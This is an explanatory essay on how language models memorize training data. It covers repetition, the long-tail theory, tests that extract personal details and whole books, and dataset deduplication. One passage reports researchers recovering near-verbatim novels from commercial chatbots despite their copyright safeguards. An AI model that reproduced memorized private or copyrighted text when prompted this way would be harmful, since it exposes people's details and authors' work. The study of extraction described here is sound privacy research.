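Many of the biographies described invented people and gave details such as birthplace, university, email address and a random identification code. The table shows how often a model gave a higher probability to a biography from its training data than to one it had not trained on. Guessing would give 50 percent. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

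| Copies in the corpus | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

In nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized less when the same number of copies was spread over 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and recommend it as a way to reduce risk. It fits the pattern of gains and forgetting, since a larger corpus puts more unrelated text between copies. But the team kept the number of copies fixed as the corpus grew. A developer who enlarges a corpus by collecting more of the web will also collect more copies of a widely shared leak, along with private details of people who were not in the smaller corpus.

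Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, with the passages appearing in only one half or one quarter of training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained on them throughout. Memorization faded even for passages with 256 copies after they stopped appearing in the data. The researchers therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

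That advice is of limited use for Elena Marsh's number, because a developer who knows where it is can delete it. Ordering is more useful for texts developers want to keep, such as medical notes that teach clinical language but also describe individual patients.

Placing data early protects it only if enough training follows, at a high enough learning rate, to overwrite it. Banaei and colleagues found that timing had almost no effect in a stage where the rate fell to zero. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Unmasking the Secret Code*, which measured exposure based on a secret's rank among all possible guesses, a constant rate gave a median exposure of 3.7 for secrets placed early and 13.3 for those placed late. With a falling rate, one model showed the opposite trend, with higher exposure for secrets that last appeared about halfway through training than for those that last appeared near the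 end.

The larger models memorized more at every level of repetition, and their memorization became measurable with fewer copies. In the table, the larger model memorizes about as much with 16 copies as the smaller one does with 64.

How much personal information a tester could recover depended heavily on what the tester already knew. Given the preceding part of a biography that had appeared 16 times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the next detail almost every time. Given only a name, it did so much less often. Email addresses were an exception, since every method the team tried recovered them. A model could complete the random identification codes when given the full text that preceded them, but not when given only the name. Occupations were hard to recover from little context, even when a tester offered the model a list of candidates. Testing for one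 type of personal information may therefore reveal little about the others.

Some information leaked without appearing in the training text. The chats came from people playing assigned characters, but the training data didn't include the descriptions of those characters. When the team gave a model a description and ten usernames, the model picked the right user up to 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The 34 percent result came from chats with 64 copies in the training data.

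The team also trained models on biographies with each copy worded differently. Given all of a biography except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail from a list with 100 percent accuracy after training on exact copies and 89 percent after training on paraphrases. Given only a name, however, the model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. The smaller model could not write out the details after training on paraphrases. These results agree with those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Varied wording makes private details easier to retrieve with a question, just as it does public facts.

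### Does frequency already separate the two?

One could object that the equal pushes hardly matter because the outcomes are so unequal. Thousands of pages mention Marie Curie's birthplace, and only one gives Elena Marsh's number. Over a long training run, gains for the birthplace accumulate while the number fades, so frequency separates the two even though the formula treats them alike.

This is largely right for a typical private detail on one page of a very large corpus. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model could barely distinguish biographies that appeared once in its training data from ones that never appeared. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked models through continued pretraining and found that the frequency of a person, place or other entity was the best predictor of whether they learned new facts about it. The models learned little about rare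 entities, and nothing about some of them.

The sorting fails when a private detail spreads. If 200 websites copy a leaked phone number, training stores it as it would a popular fact. In the Hubble experiments, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the larger model to recognize it nine times out of ten. Developers can remove duplicate text before training, but people also retell leaks in their own words, and those versions make the details easier to retrieve by name. Famous people have the same problem even without a leak, because the pages that repeat an actor's birthplace may also repeat the actor's home address.

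Appearing only once in the data also doesn't protect a private detail much in fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails may go through the same small collection several times. The model is then trained on each email several times, with little other text in between to overwrite it. In the 2019 canary experiments, three passes over a small collection made a secret much easier to guess.

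Larger models also need fewer copies of a detail to memorize it. If a model with eight times as many parameters needs only a quarter as many copies, some private details that were too rare for one model to memorize will be frequent enough for its larger successor. Larger corpora have the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on whether models or corpora grow faster.

Selecting facts by frequency also discards some that developers want. The small town's by-law appears on only one page, as Elena Marsh's number does, and a warning about a drug for a rare disease may appear in only one or two papers. Diluting these facts or placing them early in training would weaken them just as it would weaken the number. A developer could try to save them by using a larger model, repeating the documents or rewriting them in several ways. But if one of the papers also describes a patient whom readers could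 identify, the same steps would help the model memorize the patient's details.

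## Can a model know rare facts without memorizing rare details?

Counting how often a passage appears in the training data cannot separate a rare drug warning from a patient's details in the same paper. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyzes a similar problem mathematically. It shows that a learner cannot tell useful one-off examples from useless ones, and that ignoring them all makes it less accurate than it could be. The theory concerns programs that sort examples into categories, and it is less clear how much of it applies to language models.

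### The long-tail argument

Feldman tried to explain why image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" to pictures, fit their training data so closely. These programs typically label 95 to 100 percent of their training pictures correctly, even when they get only 50 to 80 percent of new pictures right. They can also fit more than 90 percent of the labels in a large collection labeled at random, which requires memorizing them. The standard theory treats such close fitting as a fault that developers should eliminate by tuning the model.

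Feldman's explanation starts from the variety within each category. Pictures of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, and these differences form a long tail, in which a few kinds of picture are common and many are rare. Any training set will contain some kinds exactly once. A classifier often cannot label a rare kind correctly until it has trained on an example, but one example may be enough for it to recognize others. Some of these single examples belong to kinds that will appear again and others are outliers that won't, but the learner cannot distinguish them because each has appeared only once.

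Suppose a company trains a program to send customers' messages to the right department. Of the 10,000 training messages, 1,000 are each the only one of their kind. Nobody knows it, but 200 of these belong to kinds that each make up one in 10,000 customer messages, and the other 800 to kinds that each make up one in 10 million. The program misdirects any message of a rare kind unless it has memorized an example of that kind.

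| One-offs the program memorizes | Messages of these kinds it gets right in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | About 201 |
| Only the 200 that recur | About 200 |
| None | 0 |

Ignoring every one-off message lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Memorizing only the 200 useful ones would be nearly as good as memorizing them all, but the program can't tell which they are, so it has to memorize 800 useless ones as well to be sure of getting them.

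Feldman proved that any learning method loses accuracy if it fails to fit one-offs, the training examples that are the only ones of their kind. The extra error is at least the number of one-offs the learner gets wrong multiplied by the average frequency of the kinds that appear once. In one calculation, Feldman took 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples were one-offs, and a learner that failed to fit them had an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. The loss depends on many kinds being rare but not too rare. If every one-off came from an extremely rare kind, ignoring them would add almost no error.

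"Useful" in this argument means only that the same kind of example will come up again. A leaked phone number that spreads to other websites is useful in that sense, so even if a learner could identify the 200 recurring messages, that would not help it separate public facts from private details.

### Testing the theory

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on pictures in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They scored each training picture the way counterfactual memorization scores a text, but counted correct labels instead of correct tokens. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 models on each collection, giving each model a random 70 percent of the pictures.

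On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 percent of the training pictures had a memorization score of 0.3 or higher. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized pictures therefore helped accuracy slightly more than a random sample did, even though they included mislabelled pictures and unusual ones.

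The results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, are closer to what the theory describes. Feldman and Zhang looked for cases in which one memorized training picture strongly affected the models' accuracy on one test picture. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test pictures, of which 774 depended on a single training picture. Without the training pictures in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72 to 45 percent, and it hardly changed on the rest. The strongest effects were almost always between near-copies or photographs from the same session, so they reflect how people assembled the collection more than they reflect rare kinds of picture. But more than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs were separate photographs of similar things.

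*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) found the same pattern in three text classification tasks, using an estimate of memorization that takes less computation. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Removing the most memorized 30 percent of training sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30 percent lowered it by 0.70. The memorized sentences included negative reviews full of praise. In a second task, which tested whether one sentence follows from another, one highly memorized example required knowing that an iPod is an MP3 player, and those two terms appeared together only once in the training set.

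Some researchers think it is too early to conclude, as the theory does, that one-off examples can't be told apart. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that current work lumps rare but valid examples together with errors. They describe tests meant to separate the two, such as checking whether independently trained models agree about an example. These tests may well catch a cat labelled as a frog, but they would not catch Elena Marsh's phone number, because the number is correct.

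### Storing details that don't matter

A classifier can memorize that a picture shows a bird without storing the picture. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) asked when a learner has to store the example itself, including details irrelevant to its task.

One of their tasks is a simplified version of what language models do. Each of many sources has its own random string of bits (zeros and ones). A training example consists of a source's name and its string up to some random point, with a few bits flipped by chance. In the test, the learner gets a source's name and another such opening, and has to predict the next bit. If it has seen only one example from that source, any bit in that example could be the answer, and nothing else in the training data helps to predict it. The learner therefore has to store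 nearly the whole example, including the flipped bits, because it can't tell which ones they are.

In the other task, the learner has to recognize which group an example belongs to. Suppose each example has 1,000 bits, of which its group fixes about 100 and the rest are random. Given one example from a group, the learner cannot tell the 100 fixed bits from the 900 random ones. It can still recognize a new member of the group, because a member should match the stored example in about 550 places and an outsider in about 500. But that gap is narrow, and a learner that stored much less than the full example would confuse members with outsiders more often.

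The theorem covers tasks of both types. Whatever the training method or type of model, any learner that comes close to the best possible accuracy must store a fixed fraction of all the information in its training set. This remains true after subtracting everything someone could know from understanding how the data is generated, so the remainder is unintended memorization in the formal sense. Brown, Bun and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on invented data of the second type and tried to reconstruct the one-off examples by querying the trained models. They recovered more than 97 percent of the bits on average.

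The proof assumes that groups are unrelated, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Brown, Bun and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The theorem also requires data to be scarce. When there are as many examples as groups, about 37 percent of the examples are the only ones from their group. With enough data for every group to appear several times, there are no such examples, and a far smaller model can perform the task.

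*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows how quickly the requirement falls as the number of examples per group grows. In one family of tasks, it is roughly inversely proportional to that number, so ten examples require about a tenth as much memorization as one. In the group-recognition task above, each further example cuts the requirement to about a quarter of its previous level. For the first family, the paper concludes that collecting more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy.

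### How much of this applies to language models?

Feldman and colleagues argue that a language model is a classifier too, since it sorts contexts by the token that should follow. It represents similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, so the contexts form groups, many of them rare. Extending the argument to language models this way is reasonable, but the experiments on pictures and film reviews did not involve training a model to write.

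Much of what language models recite word for word also has little to do with the long tail, because it is repeated text such as software licences and the theory concerns examples that appear once or a few times. Eichin and colleagues call the memorization of repeated text "recitation" and that of rare text "recollection". Ghosh and colleagues found a similar split in their artificial languages, where enlarging the training set made models reproduce more of the repeated strings without necessarily increasing counterfactual memorization. A developer could presumably stop a model from reciting licences without the loss of accuracy that Feldman calculated.

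Private details fit the theory poorly for another reason. Memorizing a one-off picture helps with new pictures of the same kind. Memorizing Elena Marsh's phone number helps only with other texts that contain it, and in a corpus of trillions of tokens, getting seven digits wrong has no noticeable effect on accuracy. Feldman's argument is about how much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring all one-offs, and the loss from ignoring phone numbers alone could be close to zero. The learner in the theory has only the examples and their labels, but a developer can recognize a phone number by its format and leave it out.

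Brown, Bun and colleagues prove that a learner must sometimes store incidental details to be accurate. A model trained on a single choir notice cannot distinguish the details typical of such notices from the incidental ones. After training on thousands of notices from different choirs, it can, and it no longer needs any one member's number to be accurate. Ordinary training still raises the probability of the digits, so models may memorize more than accuracy requires.

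A more recent theory, presented by Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, deals with facts directly. They divide the information a model retains into three parts: general rules, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother; facts that no rule supplies, such as who Alice's father is; and a record of which facts were in the training set, which they call excess memorization. A model can discard the third part and still know just as much about the world.

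Elena Marsh's number falls in the second part because, like the fees in the small town's by-law, it is a true fact that no rule supplies. Under the definition of Morris and colleagues, most of the information about both is unintended, whereas under this definition both are knowledge. A privacy-minded developer needs to separate the number from the fees, and neither definition does so.

Xu and colleagues also show that a model with too little memory for its facts makes confident errors as well as having gaps in its knowledge. If a model retains b bits about each fact and must accept every true claim, then when false claims vastly outnumber true ones, it must also accept at least a fraction 1/2ᵇ of the false ones. Making it more cautious doesn't help, because it would start to reject true claims as well. For example, specifying a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so a model with only 5 bits per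 birthday would accept roughly 11 of the 364 wrong dates for each person.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), which this result builds on, argues that models have orders of magnitude less memory for arbitrary facts than their number of weights would suggest, partly because structured knowledge takes up some of the capacity. In experiments with small models, Xu and colleagues found that adding more rules while keeping the number of training facts the same made the models accept more false claims, though the effect was weaker in larger models.

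Memorizing rare facts may help a model do more than recall them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorized to handle cases that were not in its training data.

### Fact frequency and question answering

Language models do badly on rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in two sets of trivia and search questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since a manual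 check found that only about 60 percent of the documents contained relevant information.

People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, but changed little on those for which few had, because the first model could rarely answer those anyway.

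A model's accuracy on a fact still depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small open model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. This is partly because a model can often reduce its loss more by predicting a generic continuation than by learning the rare correct one, as the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

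Kandpal and colleagues considered whether more data or larger models would improve on this. More web text would help little, because different web corpora cover the same facts in much the same proportions. Larger models did better, but extending the trend suggested that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. That estimate is based on models from 2022 and is best taken as a sign that increasing size alone helps slowly.

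Restricting what a model outputs can also make it less accurate about rare facts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits copying by keeping a large model's predictions close to those of a much smaller one. When the combined system wrote biographies under a gradually loosened restriction, accuracy recovered quickly for famous people and more slowly for obscure ones. The small model has learned little about obscure people, so staying close to it suppresses correct facts along with copied text.

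### Keeping facts outside the weights

All these results assume that the model has to answer from its weights. *T1* (2025) applies the theorem of Brown, Bun and colleagues to a model that checks sums. The model must store a large table of sums unless an external tool does the checking, in which case the memorization required falls to zero. A tool can't calculate a by-law's fees or a person's birthplace, so for facts like these it has to be a store that the model can consult.

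A common approach is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made accuracy much less dependent on how often a fact appears in the training data. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a system that searches the model's own pretraining corpus. But adding a search program to a finished model does not change what its weights already contain.

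Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the pretraining instead. They used a language model to mark up the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They stored these facts in a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio", and inserted a lookup request before each value in the training text.

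They then left the values out of the loss, so training never taught the model to predict "Ajaccio" at that point in the text. The model still learned to write the request and to continue from the value. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a request, a program finds the closest matching entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

The table gives results for a model with 382 million parameters. The first test measures the share of facts in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and the second measures how often the model completes a short factual statement correctly.

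| Model | Biographies | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining on the same text | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Pretraining with lookups | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Pretraining with lookups, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

On biographies, the model with lookups came close to the 34.0 percent scored by Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, although Llama 2 trained on general web text rather than on Wikipedia alone. The model with lookups matched the ordinary model on tests of general language understanding. In a comparison that used another small model, conventional retrieval did better on the statements, perhaps because whole articles cover more than single entries do.

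The bottom row shows that the separation is incomplete. Some of the statements are easy to guess, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. They tested only small models, and their database holds only facts that fit the three-part format, which excludes a by-law whose exact wording matters.

Removing a fact from a database is much easier than removing it from a model's weights, where edits can damage related knowledge. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5 percent of the data. The model then behaved like one that had never had those entries, and it kept the rest of its knowledge.

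*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) instead stores rare facts in a separate bank of parameters and fetches only the parameters relevant to each text. The parameters for the most specific topics receive few updates, all from similar text, which protects what they store from being overwritten. This would help preserve both the by-law and Elena Marsh's number.

An external database has its own privacy problem. Zhao and colleagues built theirs from the entire training corpus, and a developer who did the same with web pages would collect private details too. The choir's notice could become the entry "Elena Marsh, phone number, 555-0142". A number that appeared once might be hard to extract from a large model's weights, but in the database it would be as easy to look up as Marie Curie's birthplace, because a lookup does not depend on how often a fact appears. A system that searches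 the original documents could retrieve the whole notice.

In return, the developer gains control that they wouldn't have over facts stored in weights. Anyone with access to the database can search for every entry whose relation is "phone number", then delete those entries or restrict who can see them. The three-part format doesn't include where each entry came from or on what terms, but the developer could record that too. *KARLA* (2026) starts from a database that the user already has, so someone has at least had a chance to decide what belongs in it.

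These controls apply only to what is in the database. If the markup program fails to recognize Elena Marsh's number as a fact, the number stays in the ordinary training text, and the model can still memorize it.

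## How much personal information do trained models give back?

Language model training text contains millions of email addresses and phone numbers. Two studies from early 2026 used the prefix test to measure how often models complete them. In one, a model repeated about a fifth of the email addresses exactly. In the other, a larger model repeated about 1 percent, and most of those were guessable.

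### Two measurements

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the Pythia models on personal information from the Pile, the public corpus used to train them. They searched the Pile for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers, and checked a sample by hand, which left 483 genuine items. For each item, they gave the model up to 80 of the preceding tokens and had it continue the text using greedy decoding. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 percent of the items without an error, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 percent.

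| Type of item | Items tested | 160 million parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The larger model completed 6 of the 142 phone numbers and a 410-million-parameter model completed 5, so there is no sign that size matters much for phone numbers. (The item counts follow from the percentages that Subramani and colleagues report.) The overall figure of 13.6 percent depends on the mix of items in the sample, where email addresses outnumber phone numbers by only 3 to 2, compared with about 40 to 1 in the Pile.

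A partly correct phone number can also reveal personal information. The models got area codes right about five times as often as full numbers, and an area code suggests where a person lives. But a model could sometimes infer the area code from a town named in the prompt, without having memorized anything about the person.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures from a similar test. The researchers used three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of web pages called mC4. They took nearly 49,000 passages from mC4 in 32 languages, each containing a name, an email address and a phone number, and prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each address or number. The largest model completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone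 numbers. Luo and colleagues argue that even these rates exaggerate memorization, because the prompt often gives away most of the answer.

### Guessing an address from a name

Suppose Elena Marsh's email address is elena.marsh@gmail.com, and someone prompts a model with "name: Elena Marsh, email:". A model that never trained on her address could still guess it, since many email addresses join a first name and surname with a dot and Gmail is a very common provider.

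Luo and colleagues measure how much of an answer the prompt already contains. They remove capitals, spaces and punctuation from both, split the address at the @ sign and drop the ending ".com". For each part, they find the longest run of characters that also appears in the prompt and divide its length by the length of the part. The first part, "elenamarsh", appears in full and scores 1. The second part, "gmail", does not, but its last four letters appear in the word "email", so it scores 0.8. The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by length:

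(10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15 ≈ 0.93

If her address began with "kestrel72" instead, the only overlaps would be "el" and "mail", and the score would fall to 0.43. For phone numbers, the measure compares only the digits.

The email addresses the largest model completed had an average score of 0.90, while those it missed averaged 0.50. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts that scored below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. In many of the successes with phone numbers, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed only in the last one or two digits. Half of these successes were in French, where the passages included many near-identical numbers.

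The researchers also prompted the models with only a name, or a name and one other detail. When these prompts were in each passage's own language, the models gave the correct email address at most 0.06 percent of the time. About 80 percent of the correct addresses were at Gmail, and most followed a common pattern based on the name. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the prompt gave the name in Latin letters.

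The strongest evidence that the models were guessing comes from about 17,000 passages whose email addresses did not appear in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the models completed these addresses about as often as ones they had trained on. A guessable address involves little unintended memorization under the formal definition, because a good reference model predicts it almost as well.

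A few of the largest model's successes are harder to explain as guesses. It completed one English phone number with an overlap of only 0.20, and one email address in a Belarusian passage with no overlap at all. The phone number may well be memorized. It is less clear whether the email address is, because the overlap measure compares characters and would miss a name written in Cyrillic in the prompt and in Latin letters in the address.

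### What accounts for the difference?

Guessing alone cannot explain why the two studies' results differ, because the 19.6 percent and 1.08 percent rates both include guessable addresses. Both studies used prompts of similar length and greedy decoding, but their rates differ by a factor of about 18 for both email addresses and phone numbers. The lower rates come from a model with almost twice as many parameters.

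The corpora are one likely reason. The Pile combines 22 collections, including emails and technical discussions, in which the same person's address may recur in many messages. Subramani and colleagues sampled from five broad kinds of source, so collections like these may have had a large influence on the result. Luo and colleagues used web pages that gave a name, an email address and a phone number close together, and many such pages are probably ordinary contact pages. Their larger models also had to learn 61 languages, which leaves less capacity for details in any one of them. Finally, Luo and colleagues let the models generate only 15 tokens, so a longer address would count as a failure even if the model had memorized it.

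Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Luo and colleagues repeated earlier privacy tests on GPT-J, which was also trained on the Pile, and report that the results support their explanation. Guessing therefore probably accounts for some of the Pythia results too.

It is unclear how many of the matches were memorized rather than predictable, because Subramani and colleagues did not test the models on addresses missing from the training data. In a test on Wikipedia prose by Cooper and colleagues, predictability could explain about a quarter of the 10-token matches. Email addresses and phone numbers are also short, but the share could be quite different for them. A model can also copy an IP address from the prompt, since a computer log may list the same address several times.

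Luo and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. Excluding prompts with a high overlap also removes any address that a model could have guessed but has in fact memorized. For the addresses that remain, a failure under greedy decoding does not rule out memorization. Luo and colleagues partly make up for this by trying eight membership inference methods on about 24,500 passages. The scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. This is good evidence about typical passages, but not about rare exceptions.

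Both studies also leave out fine-tuning, where a model may see the same records many times. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines personal information that appears only in the input, not in the output the model is trained to produce. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to sort customers' emails by topic. The model may memorize phone numbers in the emails even though it doesn't need them for the task.

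### A check with random codes

Random codes are a cleaner test of memorization than email addresses because a person's name doesn't help a model guess the code. The *Hubble* experiments showed that models can complete random identification codes from biographies in their training data. Models can therefore store arbitrary personal details, so the near-zero rates in the multilingual study cannot be a general limit.

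The two results are compatible because many of the biographies appeared repeatedly in the Hubble corpus, and most people's contact details do not appear that often on the web. Elena Marsh's phone number, which appears on a single page, is probably like the typical case in the multilingual study. The Hubble results would be the better guide if 200 websites copied it.

### Does verbatim memorization predict leaks in chat?

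A stranger who wants Elena Marsh's number is more likely to ask a chatbot for it than to type the beginning of the choir's notice. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* compares these two methods. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies containing personal information, trained them further to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details in different ways.

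Models that were better at reproducing the biographies word for word did not necessarily reveal more in chat. Details were easier to extract from models that were better at using what they had learned, even when those models were smaller. Some types of detail were also easier to extract than others. This agrees with the biography experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li.

A prefix test may therefore overstate or understate the risk in a chatbot. A model might complete the choir's notice perfectly but fail to give Elena Marsh's number when a user asks for it, or it might give the number correctly even though it garbles the notice.

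Commercial systems also add text to the user's prompt, such as instructions or documents from a search. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* used 50,000 web passages to measure the effect of an added document on three models trained to follow instructions. The added text reduced the number of passages the models were likely to complete, but nearly all the changes involved passages close to the cut-off for counting as extractable. Passages that a model had memorized strongly usually remained extractable, and some other passages became extractable only when the prompt included another document, even an irrelevant one. So adding search to a chatbot may lower its average leak rate without protecting the people whose details it has memorized best.

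### Books as evidence of long memorized passages

Short details are hard to interpret because a model may have guessed them. Books provide the strongest evidence that models store long passages, because a model could not guess a whole novel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose half of the books at random from a pirated collection and the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They applied the prefix test along the full length of each book and counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it exactly.

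Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, from which the test extracted about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, essentially all of *1984* and 49 percent of *The Alchemist*. The researchers also got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel, starting from the book's first few words. But the test extracted less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel that was also in the training data. The model's average across random passages from the whole collection was about 0.6 percent.

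The controls make chance an implausible explanation. In tests of Llama models on books published after their training, no passage came near the threshold except copyright notices and well-known quotations.

Even these figures undercount what the model has memorized. In their later study, Cooper and colleagues used newer books by the same authors as a baseline. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

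Requiring an exact match also hides some memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested an open model on Wikipedia passages from its training data. A single greedy attempt extracted 0.61 percent of the passages exactly, and 1.62 percent when up to five tokens could differ. Also allowing for random sampling raised the figure to at least 2.57 percent, while the rate for articles written after training stayed close to zero. In a similar test on *The Great Gatsby*, typical differences between the output and the book were as small as a space beside a dash.

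Commercial products have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these do not always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four widely available products. In the most successful runs, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3. They recovered only 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so that figure is weak evidence of how much the model had memorized.

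Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. The settings differed between products, so the results can't be used to rank them. All four models are more than a year old, and the rates for current products may be quite different.

### From novels to phone numbers

These results do not transfer directly to private details, mainly because famous books are so widely copied and quoted. A phone number on one web page is more like *Sandman Slim*, which was in the training data but was barely memorized, while a number that spreads across the web is more like a famous quotation. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still complete well-known quotations from one of them, probably because it had trained on copies of those quotations from elsewhere.

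When a model reproduces a novel, each page it gets right also helps it produce the next. But someone looking for Elena Marsh's number may have only her name, so the model has to produce the number without the rest of the notice as context.

A copy of a novel with a few wrong words is still a copy, but a phone number with one wrong digit probably belongs to someone else. But an exact-match test can miss a real leak if the model formats the number differently, such as "555 0142" instead of "555-0142".

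Llama 3.1 70B memorized little of the average book but nearly all of *1984*. Similarly, a model with a leak rate of 1 percent may never produce most people's details but produce a few people's every time someone supplies the right prompt.

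## What does curating the training data achieve?

The surest way to stop a model from memorizing Elena Marsh's phone number is to keep the number out of its training data. Developers can attempt this through curation, which means choosing, filtering, deduplicating, masking or rewriting text before training. They do much of this to make the model more capable, and any gain in privacy is a side effect.

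### Choosing sources and honouring opt-outs

A developer starts by deciding which collections of text to use. A corpus of encyclopedia articles and books would give Marie Curie's birthplace many times and would probably leave out the choir's notice, though it would leave out the small town's by-law too. Some developers choose sources by their legal status. The Common Pile, which the research group EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, contains only openly licensed and public-domain text. Choosing text this way deals with copyright but not privacy, since a public-domain court judgment can still describe someone's divorce.

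Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated collectors to stay away. The file normally affects only later visits, but the Swiss team that built Apertus, an open model from 2025, also removed pages from older collections if the site had since opted out. If the choir's website opted out, its copy of the notice would disappear from the corpus. If a site about Marie Curie opted out, almost nothing would change, because thousands of other pages give her birthplace.

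An owner cannot easily tell whether a developer has honoured the request. One proposed check is to hide invented text on a page and later test whether a model has memorized it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, hid ten copies of an invented 100-token sequence in each of 100 books and fine-tuned a model on them. They could distinguish these sequences from similar unused ones with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the score only to 0.87. Varying the copies matters because developers routinely delete identical ones, which would otherwise remove most of the hidden text.

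### Finding copies

Web corpora contain a lot of repeated text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times in C4, a popular collection of web pages. C4's makers had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs.

Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues' program joins the whole corpus into one string and sorts its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from some position to the end. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. "Ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two suffixes that begin with it are next to each other. Sorting also groups the suffixes that begin with any other repeated passage, so the program needs to compare only neighbours. If two neighbours share their first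 50 tokens or more, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

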